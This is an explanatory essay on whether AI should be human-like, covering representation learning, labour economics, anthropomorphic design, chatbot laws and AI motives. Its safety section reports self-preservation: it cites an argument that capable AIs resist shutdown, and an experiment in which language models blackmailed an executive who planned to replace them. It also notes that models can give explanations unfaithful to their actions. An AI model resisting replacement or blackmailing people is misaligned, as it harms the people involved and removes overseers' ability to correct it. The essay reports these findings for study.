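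The new work also builds directly on human mathematics. OpenAI's models proved in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts, including Michael Douglas and Leonard Gross, accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems posed by people, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. That is a large number of research results, but most of the problems remain unsolved.

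### When human-like representations help

A third possibility, between copying a person's answers and copying the workings of the brain, is to give a machine a human-like sense of which things are alike. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measured this in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* with questions such as whether a wolf is more like a dog or a shark. They counted a model's representations as more human-like the more often its answers agreed with people's.

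They predicted that this likeness would have a U-shaped relation to few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples. Imagine a teacher who describes an unfamiliar animal to a student only by such comparisons. Let ε be the chance that the student's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on any one comparison. The useful information in each comparison, in bits, is

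C = 1 + ε log<sub>2</sub> ε + (1 − ε) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε)

and the number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If they disagree 10 per cent of the time, the student needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as a student who always agrees. At 30 per cent the figure is 8.4, and at 50 per cent the comparisons carry no information at all. At 90 per cent it falls back to 1.9, because a student who knows that the teacher's answers are nearly always the reverse of her own can simply turn them round.

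Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 computer-vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The models learned new categories of pictures from 1 to 80 examples each. Those with high or low likeness to people learned better than those in the middle, even after allowing for their performance in original training. The most human-like models also coped better with misleading photographs and were better at recognising familiar objects in sketches and paintings. The researchers conclude that likeness is often "sufficient, but not necessary" for these benefits.

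The theory explains the right-hand side of the U, where models are most like people, better than the left, where they are least like them. To fit the theory, models on the left would have to reverse human judgements systematically, and it is hard to see why a vision model would consider a wolf more like a shark than like a dog. These models may instead have found other good ways to represent pictures. The tests also used categories that people had chosen and labelled, so the teacher was always human. Likeness to people should help less where human concepts are poor. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist struggling to learn from a modern chemist's demonstration, and a machine that shared the alchemist's concepts would struggle too.

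A comparison of existing models cannot show that human likeness causes better learning, since some other feature might produce both. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead made existing models more human-like. They trained a "teacher" model to reproduce human judgements of similarity, then used it to adjust several leading vision models. The adjusted models grouped pictures more as people do, from fine distinctions between similar things to broad ones such as living and non-living. They matched people's judgements and uncertainty more closely, generalised better from few examples and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. This is stronger evidence that some human likeness improves performance, at least for recognising the things people care about in images.

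### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that developers cannot, in practice, reach fully human-like cognition by collecting more data about people. They offer a proof that the task is intractable, meaning that the computing time any method needs grows unmanageably fast as situations become more complex. If the time doubled with each extra bit of description, a situation described in 100 bits would take a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

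Under generous assumptions, an imaginary engineer can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and can use any learning method. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might. The program only has to do noticeably better than choosing at random.

The proof links her task to a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard. In that problem, someone receives examples from one of two kinds of source. A short program can predict every example from the first kind perfectly, but no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin on the second. If the engineer had a fast method that always worked, she could tell which kind of source she had by running the method on the examples and testing whether the resulting program predicted new ones well. A fast method for her task would therefore solve the hard problem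 quickly too, which would contradict a widely believed but unproved assumption about what computers can do efficiently.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, but human behaviour is one particular, highly structured source. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and account for the patterns that actual learning systems favour. Finding the shortest route through any set of towns is intractable in the same sense, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day.

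Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, and Maia illustrates it. A typical chess position has at least 20 legal moves, so guessing at random would match a human player's move about 5 per cent of the time or less. Maia-3, which learned only from records of human games, matches it 57.1 per cent of the time. Chess is a tiny part of human behaviour, and Maia's success does not show that all of it can be learned. But the theorem is supposed to rule out even a modest improvement on chance, and it gives no reason why human behaviour in general should be harder to learn than human chess moves, which Maia has partly learned.

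Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to attempts to make machines human-like, and would not rule out a machine reaching or exceeding human-level performance by other means.

### Which tasks favour each approach

Human examples matter least where a machine can practise easily and check its results exactly. Go meets both conditions, and so does mathematics when software can verify each step of a proof. Programming meets them in part, because a test can show that a program runs but not that it does what the customer wanted. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* similarly distinguishes mathematics and code, where answers are verifiable, from readers' preferences, which are subjective.

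Human knowledge is much more valuable where practice is slow or dangerous. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug designed with AI still needs real trials, which take time. An agent that tried to learn medicine from experience alone would have to harm patients to rediscover which common drugs are poisonous in large doses. It is far better to learn that from a textbook and experiment only on questions that textbooks don't cover.

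For some tasks, a machine needs to learn how humans behave. A chess tutor needs to know which mistakes a beginner is likely to make, and a perfect player's games contain very few of them. Even then, more human data is not always better, since the tutor needs games by beginners rather than grandmasters.

Many useful tasks combine these conditions. A system that teaches Spanish can use human writing to learn the language and records of past pupils to predict their mistakes. It can then learn from exam results which lessons work, including ones no human teacher would have thought to try.

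## Whether human-like systems serve people better

A program that teaches Spanish could help teachers plan lessons, or a school could use it to employ fewer of them. Pupils might learn faster with it but also trust it too much. Whether AI should be human-like therefore depends partly on how it affects the people who work with it, talk to it or compete with it for jobs.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the imitation game gave AI a goal that is bad for workers. He distinguishes automation, in which machines take over what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do things they could not do before.

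Whether a program replaces workers or helps them affects how well they can bargain. Suppose a translator's work is worth $300 a day to an agency and nobody else can do it, so she can ask for up to $300. If a program does the same work for $20 a day, the agency has no reason to pay her more than $20. But if the program only finds technical terms for her, and she translates twice as much, her day may be worth nearly $600.

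Brynjolfsson adds that an employer cannot own what is in a worker's head. Nobody knows enough to run even a medium-sized business alone, so companies have had to spread knowledge and some power among many people. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and control it centrally. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but people whose work was no longer needed would be in a weak position if the machines' owners decided to keep more for themselves. Economic power also tends to bring political power, so these people might be trapped, with no way to reverse the change.

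He also thinks automation creates less value in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all work in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value that economies have added since then comes from new goods and services. This argument is persuasive for machines that only repeat existing tasks, but less so for machines that match human inventors and scientists, because inventors and scientists produce new things. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026, for example, did work that mathematicians do.

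According to Brynjolfsson, researchers like to copy human abilities because people prove that such abilities are possible, and managers like automation because the savings are easy to measure. US tax law also favours automation by taxing wages more heavily than capital gains. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He would remove this advantage rather than have officials decide which inventions augment people, since most technologies both automate some work and augment people.

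A machine can replace people without resembling them, although Brynjolfsson writes of "human-like" AI. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of the automatic telephone switch, which almost eliminated a job that had employed more than 200,000 Americans. The switch did not think or speak like an operator. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine does their task more cheaply, however it does the task. Brynjolfsson's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid targeting human jobs than to avoid human-like ways of thinking.

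### When automation helps other workers

Agrawal and colleagues doubt that automation has to hurt workers as a group. Most London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to pass a test on the city's roads. Phone maps automated this skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the same maps, combined with apps such as Uber, let almost anyone with a car do similar work.

They make the point with a model in which a job has two tasks, such as navigating and driving, and only some workers are good at navigating. Suppose a skilled worker doing both tasks produces $100 of value in a two-hour shift, and anyone can earn $60 elsewhere in the same time. Firms hire only skilled workers and pay them between $60 and $100.

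Now a program takes over the navigation. Any worker can spend the whole shift driving, which would double the output to $200 if dividing the job wasted no output. If it wastes 40 per cent, $120 remains. If the program costs $30, $90 is left to pay the worker. An unskilled worker's pay can rise from $60 to $90, while a skilled worker who used to earn the full $100 loses $10.

This result depends on having many unskilled workers and enough demand to employ them all. If everyone already had the skill, nobody would gain and wages could fall. Even a program that no firm adopts can reduce skilled workers' pay, because firms can threaten to use it. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that augmentation can increase inequality if it mainly helps people who already have rare and valuable skills.

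*Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. They say in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies may invest too little in such technologies, partly because of a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Gans replies in *WTF is pro worker AI* that their work does not make clear what pro-worker AI is. Phone maps, for example, made the ability to drive more valuable and knowledge of London's roads less valuable, and the definition alone does not settle whose skills should count.

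### Evidence on jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs that AI was replacing workers in the records of ADP, a US payroll company. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in the sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

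Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse, with employment falling by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rising by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and it grew because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

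Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on how people use its Claude models. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tended to have Claude do tasks for them. Where people tended to use it as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits the theory of the Turing Trap, but both kinds of use involved the same family of models. So if AI caused the difference, it was because of how people used the models, not whether their designers had aimed at human-like intelligence.

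The study does not show that AI was the cause. Some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Education may be a rival explanation, but it may also be part of how AI has its effect, if AI is best at replacing what people learn from textbooks.

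The best evidence that AI can assist workers comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents that Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published in 2025. When a language model suggested replies, the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Copying human skill helped novices, as Agrawal and colleagues would expect. But a firm can use such a system to train novices faster or to hire fewer of them, and the study does not show which happened later.

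Other evidence suggests the effects on workers have been small. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported that chatbots had not significantly changed pay or hours in 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI. Their data ended before the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

### Effects of human-like design on users

Human-like reasoning may make cooperation easier, as Ying and colleagues argue, but many commercial systems add only human-like features such as a name, a voice or the word "I". These features can affect trust. In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested 100 people in a driving simulator and found that they trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human voice and the name Iris than when it drove the same way without them.

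Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers that appeared to come from a language model. People rated the information as more accurate when a voice accompanied the text. Replacing "the system" with "I" also raised the ratings, but in only one context. A voice does not make an answer more accurate, so adding one increased trust without giving people a good reason for it.

A human manner can also disappoint people. Cammy Crolic and colleagues (2022) found that customers who were already angry were less satisfied with a chatbot if it seemed human, because they had expected it to do more. They found no such effect in customers who were not angry.

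The benefits of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, may depend on how much people use them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, largely because users felt heard. In a longer experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. Heavier users were also lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

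Attachment is also a risk when the chatbot's owner has interests of its own. Marcus, quoted in Communications of the ACM, warns that people tell chatbots "their most private details" because they have a kind of relationship with them. A company could use those details, and the user's trust, to sell things.

### Laws on human-like chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that only provide customer service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is artificial. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service.

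When an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for children. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children, and required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. It also prohibited providers from designing a service to replace human company or make users dependent, and so went further than California's law in trying to limit attachment itself.

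Telling people that a chatbot is artificial does more to prevent deception than attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that Eliza was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private. Companies may also have a strong reason not to disclose this. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as skilled staff, but when it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

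### Human motives and machine safety

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (2024), Dietrich, Fields and colleagues object that researchers often confuse human intelligence with human psychology. Intelligence includes abilities such as reasoning, language and making tools, whereas psychology also includes motives and emotions. They argue that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. They think that building one out of curiosity would be as wrong as having a child out of boredom, and that building one as a worker would create a slave.

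Human motives could also make a machine dangerous to people. One that feared death would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and an ambitious one might seek power that nobody had given it. People have long experience of ambition in one another and restrain it with contracts, courts and elections, but these methods work partly because no person can make thousands of copies of himself.

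Leaving out human psychology might not remove the danger. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 language models access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, many of the models tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them, and Claude Opus 4 did so 96 per cent of the time. The models may have imitated human stories, or they may have worked out that a replaced model cannot pursue its goals. The result does not show which, and only imitation would count against training on human behaviour.

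A machine unlike people might have safer motives but be harder to understand. Dietrich and colleagues point out that AlphaFold deals only with correlations between strings of bits, although people think of it as working with proteins. This helps it detect patterns that people miss, but leaves it unable to explain them in human terms. Scientists can check its predicted protein structures in a laboratory. The lack of explanations would be a much more serious problem in a system that ran a power grid, because people would need to anticipate harmful actions in time to prevent them.

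People can sometimes understand a system whose methods are unfamiliar. Researchers worked out, for example, how a small network used trigonometry to add numbers. A human-like system is not necessarily open about its reasons, since people hide their motives and a language model can give a plausible explanation that does not match what it did. Human-like reasoning makes a system easier to understand only if that reasoning produces its behaviour.

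Dietrich and colleagues want AI to share one part of human psychology, the motivation and ability to work in a team. Such a system would recognise when it needs help, understand its colleagues' strengths and weaknesses, and care about their goals. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, question whether engineers can separate these social abilities from the rest of human life. People learn to understand one another under pressures such as vulnerability and the risk of exclusion, and their biases can foster trust and help them predict others more quickly. Alon and colleagues still suggest that human-like social intelligence perhaps should not be the goal, partly because avoiding it may discourage people from treating machines as human.

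A small experiment suggests that an agent can adapt to how people play without playing like them. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Agents trained only with copies of themselves worked poorly with people, because they chose moves that suited a partner who played as they did. Agents trained with a model of human play did better. The game is far simpler than most teamwork, and the experiment did not test whether an agent cared about its partner.

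### Diversity, partnership and effects on society

In *The next Turing tests*, published in *Science* in August 2026, Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five co-authors proposed a different way to judge AI. As CHIA explains, their three criteria are diversity, partnership and systemicity.

Diversity concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a related point at a conference on Turing's test, that there is no general intelligence, only trade-offs. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports her view that current AI is good at achieving a set goal but lacks the curiosity and spontaneous play of human children.

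Evaluators could measure diversity by listing what a role requires and testing each requirement separately. Suppose a hospital needs a system to answer calls at night, and the system must score at least 60 on medical knowledge, clear speech and knowing when to call a doctor. System A scores 95, 95 and 40, while system B scores 70 on all three. A has the higher average, 77 against 70, but only B meets every requirement. Some roles, such as standing in for people in a pilot study, require a human-like profile. The proposal is therefore compatible with the paper by Ying and colleagues, which Collins also co-wrote.

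Partnership concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Researchers can measure this by comparing how people and machines perform separately and together, then testing the people again without the machine. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

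Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An employer who cares only about the result may therefore do better to automate some tasks than to augment the people who do them. This possibility counts against Brynjolfsson's hope that augmentation will usually have the advantage over automation.

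Systemicity concerns whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, including people who never chose to use it. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that ideas from a language model helped people write stories that readers considered more creative, but also made the stories more alike. Testing one writer at a time would not have revealed the similarity. To measure wider effects, researchers could introduce a system in some schools or towns before others and compare them. They could also follow a whole economy, but the payroll study shows that it is hard to isolate AI's effects that way, even with more than three years of data.

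Without a single scale, it is harder to say how much AI has improved in a year or to write a law that applies above a certain level of ability. Companies could also publish only the results that favour them. The criteria can conflict, as when an AI tutor helps pupils but puts teachers out of work, and someone must then decide which effect matters more. With a single score, such decisions are hidden in the weights, but the weights are at least the same for every system.

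Partnership and systemicity depend on the users as well as the machine. The same AI tutor might do well in a school that uses it for hints and badly in one that uses it for answers. Developers would still need direct tests of what a system can do, because its effects on society will appear only after release, and they have to know before then whether it can, for example, break into a bank's computers.
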